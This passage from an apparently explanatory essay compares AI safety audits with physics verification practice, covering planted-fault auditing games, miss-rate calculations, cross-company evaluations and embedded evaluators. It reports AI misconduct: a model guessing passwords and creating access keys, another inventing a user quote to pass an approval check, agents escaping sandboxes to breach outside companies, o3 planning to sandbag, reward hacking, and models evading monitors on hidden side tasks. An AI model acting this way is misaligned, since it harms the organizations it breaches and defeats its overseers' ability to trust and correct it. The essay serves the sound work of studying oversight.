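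AuditBench also shows that the success of an audit depends heavily on how the researchers planted the fault. Sheshadri and colleagues trained some models on synthetic documents, as Marks and his colleagues did in part, and others on demonstrations of the behaviour. The models trained on documents were easier to audit. The researchers also trained the models not to confess, and better training of this kind made the audits harder. An auditor's miss rate therefore means little without a description of the planted faults.

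### How many planted faults are enough

Suppose that an auditor misses a share *m* of planted faults. The probability of finding all of *n* faults is then (1 − *m*)ⁿ. If the auditor does find all of them, we can ask how large *m* could be before such a perfect score became implausible. Setting the probability at 5% gives the upper limit with 95% confidence:

*m* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

For 10 faults this is 1 − 0.741, or 26%, so an auditor who finds all 10 may still be missing a quarter of such faults. The same reasoning gives limits for auditors who miss one fault.

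| Planted faults | Missed | Highest plausible miss rate (95%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 95% |
| 10 | 0 | 26% |
| 10 | 1 | 39% |
| 20 | 1 | 22% |
| 30 | 0 | 10% |
| 30 | 1 | 15% |
| 59 | 0 | 5% |
| 300 | 0 | 1% |

The row with 20 faults matches LIGO's open injections, of which its search missed one. The March 2025 game belongs in the first row at best, because its four teams all examined the same fault. It gives some evidence about how teams differ, but almost none about other faults.

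AuditBench has enough models for a useful limit. If an agent found the fault in all 56, the formula would give a limit of about 5%. But four models with the same behaviour are not independent tests, because an agent that thinks to ask about AI regulation, for example, may catch all four models with a fault on that topic. With only 14 independent tests the limit would be 19%, and the true figure lies between the two.

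Auditors also need benign models to measure their rate of false alarms. By the same formula, an auditor who clears 10 out of 10 benign models may still have a false alarm rate of one in four.

The miss rate tells us how much a clean audit should change our minds. Suppose that before the audit there is a 5% chance that a model has a serious hidden fault, and that the auditor never raises a false alarm. If the audit finds nothing, the chance that the fault is there anyway is

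0.05 × *m* / (0.05 × *m* + 0.95)

If 5% of models have a hidden fault, a model that passes an audit with a 26% miss rate still has about a 1.4% chance of having one. That chance is about 0.5% if the miss rate is 10%, and about 2.6% if it is 50%. The 5% is illustrative, since nobody knows the real figure. Passing an audit that misses a quarter of faults lowers the estimated risk roughly fourfold, which is useful but far from proof that the model is safe.

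Repeating the audit helps less than it appears to, for the same reason that a third detector helped LIGO so little. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a fault is of a kind that none of a company's audits can detect, perhaps because the model recognizes every audit as a test. If each audit independently misses 26% of the other faults, one audit misses 33% of all faults, two miss 16% and three miss 12%, and no number of audits can bring the figure below 10%.

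Anthropic's audit could have such a blind spot because the investigator and the judge were both Claude models, trained by the same company as the model under test and probably on much of the same data. A judge that shares the target's idea of acceptable behaviour would not mark it down. Anthropic does test for one such bias, whether a model grades a transcript more leniently when told that a Claude model wrote it. Mythos 5.1 was slightly more lenient, the first model to show this bias since Claude Opus 4.7, which implies that Mythos 5, the judge in the audit, did not show it. Adding investigators and judges from another company would test for biases that nobody has thought of.

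### Whether planted faults resemble natural ones

All these figures are for planted faults, but we want to know about faults that arise during training. LIGO could plant a realistic signal because general relativity predicts the shape of the wave from two merging black holes. We have no comparable theory of what a misaligned model looks like. Researchers plant the faults they can imagine, which may be easier or harder to find than those that arise during training.

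The AuditBench result is the clearest evidence that the method of planting matters. If faults planted through documents and through demonstrations differ in how hard they are to find, there is no reason to expect a fault that emerges by accident from ordinary training to match either. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* describes its password-locked models as an "imperfect proxy". A strategic sandbagger would underperform because it had worked out that this served some other goal, while a password-locked model underperforms because the red team trained it to.

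In 2026, Anthropic found a natural, unintended fault in its own training. Part of the training for Mythos 5.1 had the model operate a computer through its screen. In a small share of these tasks, the model met a login page and had no password. The training rewarded it for finishing the task anyway, so it learned to guess common passwords or, in more extreme cases, to create new access keys for itself. Staff noticed this while reading transcripts by hand early in the training, then built a test with new tasks to see how far the behavior had spread. Mythos 5.1 and every Claude model already in public use tried to guess the login details in 100% of the test runs.

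The behaviour was therefore not subtle, at least in front of a login page, but it depended on the situation. On a fixed set of older training tasks, an automatic classifier for the misuse of passwords and keys flagged every model in fewer than 0.01% of episodes and did not flag Mythos 5.1 at all. These results are not directly comparable with the earlier figure, because the classifier counts only clear-cut cases. Still, an auditor who had only the older tasks would have concluded that the problem hardly existed. An implanted secret loyalty or fondness for chocolate is likely to turn up across many conversations, so an auditor has many chances to find it.

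The faulty tasks got into the training because Anthropic had checked them for loopholes with older, less capable models that could not find them, and had not checked the oldest tasks again after improving its procedure. It later judged that around half of its computer tasks either rewarded cheating or left room for it, and temporarily removed them. An audit that relies on a weaker model can miss faults in the same way, and the audit of Mythos 5.1 also used an older model, Mythos 5, as its investigator. However, Anthropic found that weaker models could discover more of the loopholes if they had much more computing time.

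Anthropic lists seven blind spots for its audit, including very long tasks, situations with several AI agents working together, conversations in languages other than English, and tasks that are impossible without breaking out of the sandbox. All of these are common in real use or have already caused trouble there, and a planted personality trait tests none of them.

Evidence also suggests that planted faults are harder to find than natural ones. Researchers who plant a fault usually hide it on purpose. Marks and his colleagues trained their model not to reveal its objective, and Sheshadri and colleagues found that better concealment training made the fault harder to find. By contrast, the natural faults that Anthropic describes were mostly visible. When Fable 5.1 read files outside its sandbox, it made no attempt to hide this. In one case from the monitoring of real use, the model invented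 a quotation from the user to get past an approval check, and the whole exchange was recorded.

The sandbagging game was also hard because the red team could train a model to underperform without any visible reasoning. Today's models do much of their complex reasoning in written text that a monitor can read, so a model that decided to sandbag might well write that down. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* acknowledges that assuming invisible reasoning is probably too pessimistic for current systems, but justifies it as preparation for future ones. The assumption may be becoming more realistic. Mythos 5.1 can control the contents of its written reasoning more reliably than most earlier Claude models, which Anthropic takes as weak evidence that it will be harder to monitor.

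The argument from natural faults is flawed because we know only about the faults that somebody found. Any that stay hidden do not appear in system cards, so the known cases will always look easy. Gravitational-wave researchers had the same problem before 2015. We therefore can't tell from the evidence whether a miss rate from planted faults is too high or too low for natural ones. A failure in an auditing game is easier to interpret than a success. The sandbagging game shows that current methods cannot reliably detect at least one kind of fault, whereas finding all 14 behaviours in AuditBench would show only that an auditor can find those behaviours and others much like them.

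LIGO was in a better position once it had real signals to copy, and AI developers can now copy real faults in a similar way. For Opus 5.5, Anthropic broadened its audit to include longer tasks, impossible tasks and scenarios modelled on real incidents. It had already been giving the investigator some real sessions in which a model had behaved recklessly, with instructions to explore how they might continue. Tests based on real behaviour start from a fault that occurred naturally, so researchers need not wonder whether it is realistic. These tests do not help with faults that have not yet come to light, and Anthropic uses real sessions sparingly because relying on a few would tie the audit too closely to those situations.

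### Planting faults without telling the auditors

In the published games, the auditors knew that they were in an exercise. The teams in March 2025 did not know what was wrong with the model, but they had no release date to meet. People who audit a real model before its release may expect to find nothing serious, because they usually haven't before. Secretly planting a fault would show how they behave under those conditions. It would also test what happens afterwards, including whether a bad score reaches anyone with the authority to delay the release, and whether that person believes it. The Big Dog was useful to LIGO mostly for this reason.

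Anthropic openly plants faults in tests called SHADE-Arena and LinuxArena. It tells a model to carry out a hidden side task during ordinary work and measures how often the model succeeds without a monitor noticing. In LinuxArena, Mythos 5.1 succeeded in 22% of runs with extended reasoning off and 13.9% with it on. The monitor was built on Claude Opus 4.8, the same model the company uses to check its internal traffic. These are the closest figures in the system card to a miss rate, and Anthropic deserves credit for publishing them. The monitor's true miss rate may be higher, because a run doesn't count as a success if the model failed at the side task and the monitor didn't notice the attempt.

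Like LIGO's open injections, these tests measure the monitor but provide little evidence about the people who read its alerts. They also cover only models that have been told to misbehave, so they measure how well a model can hide misbehavior, not whether it would choose to.

Anthropic's list of what went into its alignment assessment of Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 includes behavioural tests, analysis of the models' internal activity, a review of the training data, monitoring of internal use and reports from external testers. It does not include a test of the whole process using secretly planted faults. Anthropic also asked Mythos 5 to compare a draft of the assessment with the company's internal discussions. Mythos 5 judged the draft accurate but pointed out that its list of blind spots left out some gaps, such as thin coverage of certain rare but serious behaviours. This review could check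 whether the report matched what the staff knew, but it could not reveal a fault they had missed. The list of what went into the assessment does not cover other developers, and Anthropic might run secret exercises without mentioning them, though unreported exercises cannot support a public safety claim.

Even a developer that regularly planted faults would need years to get a useful estimate of its miss rate. Anthropic published system cards on 24 July, 1 September and 22 September 2026, or about one a month. If it secretly planted one fault in each round of audits, it would need two and a half years to reach 30, and catching all 30 would put the miss rate at no more than 10%. That figure would also be an average over many different audits, since the company changed its audit even between the two September releases. Large sets of faulty models such as AuditBench measure the tools' miss rate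 much faster, and a few secret plants would be enough to show whether people act on what the tools find.

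## AI models tested by a second organization

A company that plants faults in its own models still chooses the faults, employs the auditors and decides what to publish. Physicists avoid this problem by having people outside the collaboration repeat the measurement. AI developers began to try something similar in 2025, when two of them tested each other's models.

### OpenAI and Anthropic swap tests

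In June and early July 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their internal safety tests on each other's public models, and both published the results on 27 August. Each accessed the other's models through the developer API, with some of the surrounding safety filters relaxed. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava et al., 2025) describes Anthropic's tests of OpenAI's GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. OpenAI (2025) tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Each company also ran the same tests on its own models.

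Anthropic mostly used an early form of its automated audit, with 250 situations and a judge from which the identity of the model being scored was usually hidden. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 cooperated with plainly harmful requests, such as help planning an attack on a sporting event, and asking directly was usually enough. Overall, o3 did as well as Anthropic's own models or better. Every model except o3 had some trouble with sycophancy, meaning they agreed with users or flattered them too much.

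OpenAI found that the Claude models followed developers' instructions well but were weaker than o3 and o4-mini against jailbreaks, prompts that trick a model into breaking its rules. In tests of factual knowledge without web access, the Claude models refused to answer up to 70% of the questions. In another test, the models had to act as a mathematics tutor who never gives the full solution. Sonnet 4 tended to give in when the user claimed that the rules had changed, while o3 tended to give in when the user appealed to authority or sympathy.

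The two companies learned less about their own models from the exercise than one might expect. OpenAI wrote that Anthropic's findings generally matched problems it was already working on, and that it had already seen o3's good results internally. This may understate how much OpenAI learned, since a company has little reason to announce that a rival surprised it. OpenAI did credit Anthropic with testing scenarios outside OpenAI's usual range, such as whether a model would report its employer's wrongdoing to the press.

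The swap revealed more about the tests than about the models. Bowman and colleagues had built their software for Claude, and it made OpenAI's models call tools in an unfamiliar format. This almost certainly explains why GPT-4o and o3 made clear errors with tools in about 6% of conversations. The software also discarded the models' hidden reasoning between turns. In SHADE-Arena, which tests whether a model can carry out a harmful side task unnoticed, Claude models succeeded much more often than OpenAI's, but Bowman and colleagues attribute most of the gap to their own set-up. OpenAI had a similar problem with an automatic grader. In one jailbreak test, the Claude models did as well as o3 once OpenAI's team allowed for the grader's mistakes. Sodium iodide experiments have the same problem with quenching factors, because a calibration made for one crystal can give misleading results for another.

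Unlike ATLAS and CMS, which measured the same particle, OpenAI and Anthropic mostly measured different things, so most of their results can't be checked against each other. Their tests for deception came closest to measuring the same thing. OpenAI used 13 simulated jobs that it had designed with Apollo Research, a British organization that tests AI models for scheming (secretly working against the people in charge). In one, the model promises a supervisor not to use a restricted tool and then finds that breaking the promise would help. OpenAI ran each job 100 times per model and found almost no difference between the two companies' models, although it had developed most of the jobs to make its own smaller models fail. Anthropic's deception scenarios were so complicated that its investigator and judge often lost track, and Bowman and colleagues published no figures for them.

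The arrangement was also fragile. Anthropic revoked OpenAI's access soon afterwards in a dispute over terms of use. According to Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests*, both companies said this was unrelated to the tests. In September 2026 they were negotiating a legally binding successor but had not reached an agreement. *OpenAI, Anthropic weigh cross-testing deal as AI safety concerns grow* (Rai, 2026) reports that the new deal would again cover only commercially available models, accessed through the public interface, and that neither company could keep the other's data.

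Government AI institutes have also had several teams run the same tests on the same model. In November 2024 the American, British and Singaporean institutes did this with Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model that anyone can download, more to compare testing methods than to judge the model. Such an exercise can expose the kind of fault that Anthropic's software introduced, because a difference between the teams' scores must come from the testers or from chance. It cannot show whether the test itself is good. After the 2025 swap, OpenAI named standard testing software as an area where the American and British institutes could be especially useful.

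### METR reads the evidence

METR, the research organization that tested Claude Opus 5.5, has also reviewed the arguments behind Anthropic's safety claims. In 2025 Anthropic began publishing reports on sabotage risk, the risk that a model acting on its own will do something that contributes to a later catastrophe. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) covered Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. Anthropic gave METR internal material, including redacted and unredacted drafts of its report, so METR could judge whether the redactions hid anything important. METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low.

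METR reviewed Anthropic's sabotage risk report on Claude Opus 4.6 twice in early 2026, because Anthropic revised it between 11 February and 3 March. In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which covers the later version, METR found the evidence generally clear but wanted more analysis in places. According to Pulse Augur, a news aggregator with machine-written summaries, METR accepted that the risk was low but worried that the model's ability to recognize tests had weakened the alignment assessment and that some misbehaviour might have gone unnoticed.

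METR raised the most substantial objection in May, when it examined Anthropic's argument about the risk of Opus 4.6 automating AI research. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) describes two problems. Part of the evidence came from a survey, and METR's earlier research had shown that well-calibrated answers to such surveys are hard to get. The argument also overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it. Anthropic planned changes to the report, and METR revised its review to account for them.

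Outside reviewers are useful because they can find missing steps in an argument, which a company's own staff may struggle to do after months of work on the same document. But these reviews resemble the work of LIGO's Detection Committee more than a replication. METR could check whether Anthropic's conclusions followed from its evidence, though the documents would not have included any misbehaviour that Anthropic's internal tests failed to record. The reviews also go out of date quickly. The May review did not apply to Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model that Anthropic already had.

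Anthropic was not obliged to ask for a review. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose the company's board, can request one. But Mowshowitz (2026) noted in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the Trust had not requested one for the August 2026 report, which contains the argument about severe misalignment discussed in the previous section.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot that applied one set of questions to Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI to assess the risk from AI agents (models that carry out long tasks by themselves) working inside the companies. METR stated that no redacted information was important to its conclusions, except where noted. Readers can compare four companies that the same people examined over the same period, which is not possible with four separate system cards. But if METR's method has a flaw, it will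 affect all four assessments.

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of a closed-off environment through an unknown software vulnerability and got into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI let two METR staff and a researcher from another nonprofit investigate this actual failure that summer. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reported that they had six days on site. There were so many records that they "had to heavily delegate" the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's. One of the three, Ryan Greenblatt, said that the agents' output often lacked key details or was wrong or overconfident. The investigators therefore had a problem with their own instrument, as Anthropic and OpenAI had in 2025.

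### The promise of employee-like access

Outsiders have usually tested the finished model shortly before its release, but the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran much earlier in development. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that no test of a finished model could have caught the attack. It adds that many risks depend on the company as much as on the model, for example on whether the company's monitors cover every internal use. An embedded evaluator, an outside tester who works inside the company with access to unreleased models, could examine both the company and its models.

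On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to bring in outside evaluators, and Sam Altman of OpenAI said his company would do the same. Both spoke of giving them access like an employee's. At the end of the month Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed a voluntary White House document that included a pledge to work with an independent outside auditor or evaluator.

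Anthropic moved first, naming Accenture, a consulting firm, as its first embedded evaluator. Faculty, Accenture's AI business, would do the work. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), dated 15 October, announced that a METR team had begun receiving employee-like access and would publish its risk assessments. SecureBio, which works on biological risks, was also an evaluator, and Anthropic was in early talks with several others, including Hugging Face.

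OpenAI followed on 16 November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which named four assessors. The terms below come from that announcement and from the assessors' statements. Mowshowitz (2026) collected many of these statements in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

| Assessor | What it examines at OpenAI | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developer, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months, two public reports |
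| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by reward), then a test of its monitors | METR sets its own priorities, but only within that one run |
| Transluce | Whether OpenAI's alignment tests capture deception, manipulation and cheating | Six weeks from early December, no publication about internal-only models |
| Goodfire | Training runs, by analysing the models' internal activity | Main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, some findings public |

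This is more than outsiders had before. Apollo is to see unreleased models, versions saved during training, training data and records of flagged behaviour. Its plan also suits a second check well, because it starts from what the developer believes. In Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), the organization proposed that evaluators should try to verify or falsify a company's specific safety claims. At OpenAI it will examine four:

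- Training did not reward models for subverting their developer's control.
- Strong tests do not provoke such behaviour.
- Models have not attempted it during internal use.
- If a model reasoned about it, OpenAI would be able to detect the reasoning.

Any of these claims could turn out to be false, and Apollo can say so in public. A general opinion that a company takes safety seriously is much harder to check.

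The four assessors still have less access than employees do. The nonprofit Transluce states in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access is "not comparable" to employee-level access. OpenAI acknowledged that METR's assessment would be narrower than the one METR had proposed in October. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, said in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal messages. She said that conversations with staff "help you find your blind spots". OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

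By early December 2026, outsiders were working inside both companies, but they had barely started. Transluce's six weeks will run into January, and Apollo's four months into March at the earliest. The agreements are considerably better than what DAMA's critics had, but the outsiders have not yet found an error.

### Who pays

Outside physicists who check a result rarely depend on the collaboration that reported it. ANAIS and COSINE-100 had their own funding, which DAMA could not cancel. AI evaluators are mostly small nonprofits, and the companies they examine decide whether to give them access.

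Anthropic pays Accenture directly. The two already run a joint business group, as Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the company they assess. Anthropic's own criteria are that evaluators should not own shares in the company or depend on it, which makes METR look like a better choice than Accenture. Anthropic has also discussed pilots with nonprofits that would use their own money.

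OpenAI does not pay Transluce for its pilot and covers only computing costs, equipment and workspace. Goodfire's independence is less clear, because its main task is to help OpenAI's researchers monitor and debug their training, which Mowshowitz compares to contract work. He also cites a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. Refusing such an offer shows some independence, but Goodfire's findings may still affect what it could sell for later.

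Evaluators can depend on a developer for information as well as money. In autumn 2026 OpenAI dismissed three employees, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reported that two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. If so, evaluators who depend on staff to point out where to look will learn less, whatever the reason for the dismissals.

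Outside organizations can test AI models without asking their makers. Gray Swan, a start-up, pays for its own public assessments and controls what it publishes, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often*. In 25 scenarios it measured reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score by exploiting a gap in the test instead of doing the task. The rate was 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, 4.1% for Claude Opus 5.5, 50.9% for SpaceXAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. A company would be unlikely to publish either of the last two figures about itself, and nobody could compare the models if each developer used its own test. Working without the developers limits the depth of Gray Swan's assessments, because it has no access to training or unreleased models. It also has some ties to the industry, having developed 12 other safety tests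 with Nvidia.

### Who controls publication

Amodei said in September that evaluators should be able to publish their main findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI promised them editorial independence. But Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reported, citing people familiar with the negotiations, that as late as 5 October both Anthropic and OpenAI wanted strict control over publication because evaluators might reveal trade secrets. The talks with Anthropic seemed to have progressed within days.

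Anthropic told Reuters that evaluators it has worked with before control their methods, conclusions and publications. With new firms, it reserves the right to comment on and approve reports. OpenAI said that it redacts confidential information but does not ask to approve whole reports, and that evaluators may disclose that it made major redactions.

Redactions matter most when they cover the evidence for an unwelcome conclusion, and Apollo's agreement with OpenAI handles this fairly well. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence, but not because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo may explain how the gap affects its conclusions. The rule for conversations is stricter. Apollo can publish something it learned from an employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can report the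 refusal. That seems workable for a single fact, though readers will not know whether the unconfirmed claim was true.

Transluce must leave results about internal-only models out of its public report, so the public will learn nothing from it about the models that Apollo argues matter most. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, which oversees safety for the foundation's board, will receive the full text. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) describes principles in which OpenAI also asked for time to fix problems before assessors publish them. This is ordinary good practice for a security flaw, but if OPERA had been able to fix the fault in its fibre before its result became public, nobody outside would have learned how a six-sigma result can go wrong.

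### Who supplies the tools: the Irregular incidents

When two companies hire the same contractor to test their models, any faults in the contractor's work can affect both companies' tests. The contractor Irregular runs cybersecurity tests in which a model tries to attack computers set up for the purpose. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had reached the open internet from test environments that were supposed to be sealed, and had broken into outside organizations' systems. Irregular was its partner in these tests. Models from Meta and Google also broke into outside companies during tests that Irregular ran in 2026.

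The similar incidents at three developers look like strong evidence that today's models are inclined to attack real targets, but the evidence is weaker if one faulty environment let all the models out. Similarly, when two detectors at Hanford picked up the same aeroplane, that did not count as two independent observations.

According to Anthropic, as reported by IT Brief New Zealand, the tests ran without the filters and monitoring that surround its public models, but the models still had their safety training. Anthropic plans to control outside testing environments more tightly and to monitor network activity and test transcripts more broadly, which would address faults in the test set-up. It began searching its records only after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack. Irregular opened its own investigation, and METR is examining Anthropic's incidents.

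A test environment left open to the outside explains how a model got out, but not what it did next. A model ordered to attack a practice network might mistake a real company's server for part of the exercise, or it might recognize the server as real and attack anyway. The second would be a fault in the model, and if it happened with models from three developers, it would count as three findings. Reading the records of each model's written reasoning may help to separate these cases, as may testing the same models in another contractor's environment. The Hugging Face attack is already some evidence of this sort, because OpenAI's agents found and used a vulnerability rather than a route that was already open.

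Shared tools are also common elsewhere. Anthropic released SHADE-Arena publicly, and both Anthropic and METR use AI agents to read records that are too long for people. If evaluators at several companies use the same model to read records, they will miss the same things. Transluce may bring some of its own tools into OpenAI, which removes one of these shared dependencies.

### When the model recognizes the test

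Irregular's environments could mislead several companies because they all used them, but evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, can mislead even testers who share nothing except the model. Test scenarios often contain giveaways, such as an invented company, suspiciously tidy files, or a temptation that appears just when the model needs it. If a model behaves better when it notices these signs, a company's own staff and an independent team will both see good behaviour, and their agreement will be falsely reassuring.

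OpenAI's share of the 2025 exercise includes a clear example of a model adapting to a test. The instructions told o3 that its capabilities were being tested, and led it to believe that its developers would remove some of its knowledge if it scored high. In its written reasoning, o3 planned to deliberately lower its score by answering some questions wrongly. Because the instructions announced the test, the example shows what a model might do when it knows it is being tested, but not how often a model would work that out for itself.

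In late 2025, Apollo Research found evaluation awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 58% of its test scenarios, according to Foxxe Labs' *Major AI Labs Begin Cross-Evaluating Safety Measures as Model Awareness Issues Emerge*. Newer and more capable models have since replaced Sonnet 4.5, and the 58% is not a rate for models in general because it depends on how realistic the scenarios are. The count can also miss cases where a model notices a test and gives no sign of it.

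When a model recognizes only some of its tests, an audit's chance of catching misbehavior can fall by less than the share of tests recognized suggests. An audit of 4,100 sessions has a 98% chance of catching a model that misbehaves in one session in 1,000. If the model recognized a random 58% of the sessions as tests and never misbehaved in those, only about 1,720 sessions would count, and the chance would fall to 82%. A second organization running another 4,100 sessions would raise it to 97%. But if the model recognized every session in which it would otherwise misbehave, the chance would be zero no matter how many sessions both organizations ran. This is plausible because the scenarios that offer a model the most serious temptations also tend to be the least realistic.

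Low scores are therefore ambiguous. GPT-6.2 Astra's 0.8% in Gray Swan's scenarios may mean that it seldom cheats, or that it recognizes the scenarios more often than Gemini does. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how people could lose control of AI, said more generally that it is very difficult to ensure that results reveal much beyond the settings of the test.

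LIGO's blind injections worked because members promised not to check whether a signal had been planted. Testers cannot hold a model to such a promise, so they need evidence of how it behaves in situations that weren't set up as tests. That need is the best argument for embedding evaluators in AI companies. Apollo's third claim concerns what models did during real work inside OpenAI, and METR will search the records of a training run for misbehaviour that OpenAI's own tests and monitors may have missed. A model may also recognize that it is being trained, but it has less reason to behave differently in a run that rewards it for finishing tasks.

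## Which of these practices one AI organization could adopt

Most of the physicists in these cases could expect a rival detector team or a sceptical laboratory to check their results. An AI company may have neither, so it has to work out which checks it can set up itself and which still need outsiders.

| Practice and case | Can reveal | Cannot reveal | Needs | Cost in physics | Nearest AI counterpart |
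|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two detectors at one collider (ATLAS and CMS) | A fault in one detector or one team's analysis | An error in theory or simulation that both use, or a chance bump in both | Two full teams that keep their results apart | About 500 million Swiss francs for the second detector's materials | Two teams with separate tools examining one model |
| Comparison with other experiments (CDF) | Which result is the odd one out | The cause | Several measurements of similar precision | Nearly ten years of work for the CMS measurement of the W mass | Several organizations measuring the same property of one model |
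| Planted signals (LIGO) | A search that overlooks signals, or a group with no agreed standard of proof | Real faults that imitate a signal, and signals unlike the planted ones | A few people who can keep a secret, and a record of every plant | Six months of work for many members | A hidden fault in a model that auditors believe is up for release |
| Outside measurement in the same beam (OPERA) | A false claim, whatever its cause | The faulty part, or an error in shared timing | Outsiders with their own instrument | A special beam, and two leaders' posts | Embedded evaluators who bring their own tools |
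| Repetition with the same material (DAMA/LIBRA) | Whether the effect appears elsewhere | What caused the original signal | Comparable crystals, or access to the originals | More than 20 years | An outside group that repeats a developer's test |

At both CDF and OPERA, the experiment's own members found the cause of the false result. An AI company that brings in outside evaluators still needs its own people who can work out why a model misbehaves.

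### Two teams for one model

CERN built one collider, and two teams, ATLAS and CMS, measure its collisions with separate detectors. Training is the expensive step in AI, so the nearest counterpart is two teams examining one model with separate tools, staff and reporting lines. Companies already examine a model through behavioural tests, monitoring and analysis of its internal activity. But these methods mostly look for different things, so they are more like the tracker and the calorimeter in one detector than like two detectors.

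A company could set up the two teams like this:

1. Managers write down the claims to test before either team starts, for example that the model does not deliberately underperform. This avoids the mismatch between OpenAI's and Anthropic's tests in 2025.
2. Each team writes its own scenarios and chooses its own AI models as investigator and judge. At least one team uses models from another developer.
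3. Each team fixes its method, and what would count as a failure, before it sees any results.
4. The teams don't discuss their findings until both have handed in a written verdict. One person sees both sets of results, as CERN's director-general did in June 2012.
5. If the verdicts differ, each team runs the other's scenarios and grades the other's transcripts.

One team could report to the head of safety and the other to a committee of the board. If both report to the executive who wants to release the model, they share a source of error from the start.

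Conflicting results are easier to resolve in AI than in physics. D0 could not put CDF's collisions through its own detector, and the bump CDF reported at 145 GeV took three years to explain. Two AI teams with the same model can run each other's tests within days. If one team's scenario provokes deception and the other team can't reproduce it, they can change one thing at a time until they know why.

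A second team would cost little compared with training. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) projects that the leading training run will cost $1.1 billion in 2026, $2.8 billion in 2027 and $6.6 billion in 2028. The second LHC detector added about a ninth to the price of the collider, and a ninth of the 2026 figure is about $120 million. Assuming $1 million per person per year for salaries and computing, a second team of 30 people would cost $30 million a year, a quarter of that amount.

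Two teams inside one company share an employer and several possible sources of error. They rely on the same records of how employees use the model, so a gap in those records would mislead both, as would evaluation awareness in the model. They have probably absorbed the same idea of what counts as misbehaviour. Both test the copy they receive, so neither verdict covers later changes to it.

A second training run would instead help show whether a fault comes from the training recipe or from an accident of one run. If two models trained in the same way both deceive their users, the recipe is probably the cause. But repeating the recipe would also repeat any flaw in it. Anthropic's password-guessing fault, for example, would not have stood out in a second run, because every Claude model then in public use had it. If the company changed the recipe for the second run, it would get a different model,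 whose good behaviour would be little evidence about the first.

The second training run is poor value for checking a safety claim. In 2026 it would cost as much as employing the 30-person team for 37 years, and it would occupy computers that the company wants for its next model. Companies can learn some of the same things from small models, or by repeating only a late stage of training, but they can't be sure that a large model would behave like the small ones.

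### Proposals for a "CERN for AI"

Some researchers want governments to jointly fund one international AI laboratory, often called a "CERN for AI". The plans differ a good deal on whether people inside the laboratory would check one another's work.

*AI and Catastrophic Risk* (Bengio, 2023) contains the clearest proposal for separate teams. Bengio, a computer scientist who shared the 2018 Turing Award, proposed a network of independent nonprofit laboratories in several democracies, funded mostly with public money, to develop AI that could defend against dangerous AI. He expected a mild rivalry between them and wanted to avoid a single point of failure. But the laboratories would share their progress, including their safety methods, so a mistaken method could spread to all of them. Bengio mainly wanted several laboratories so that if one lost control of its system, the others would have systems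 strong enough to oppose it, which differs from CERN's reason for having separate teams.

In *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, Brundage describes a coalition of companies and countries that would work on security first, then safety, and only then on more capable systems. In the safety stage, the companies would attack each other's models to find weaknesses, with "everyone checking everyone's homework". In the next stage, they would pool computers, staff and secret methods to scale up one system or a few. Companies that had been checking each other would then be working together on the same system, just as its abilities began to grow quickly. Brundage also wants outside scientists to study the models and the public to have input on how much risk to accept, which would replace part of the independent checking lost when the companies combine their work.

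Other plans focus on the single machine. The Future of Life Institute (2024), an organization that campaigns on AI risk, proposed one facility for all the most advanced training runs, with a separate international agency to monitor and verify. Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* bases its plan on the satellite organization Intelsat. A group of countries would contract one or more companies to build AGI (artificial general intelligence), defined here as AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people. Members would need approval for any large training run outside the project. The draft treaty requires the models to have been "extensively tested and evaluated" but does not say who would test them. Abecassis and colleagues suggest that members share the early, general stage of training to save money. Models built on that stage would have a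 common origin and possibly common faults.

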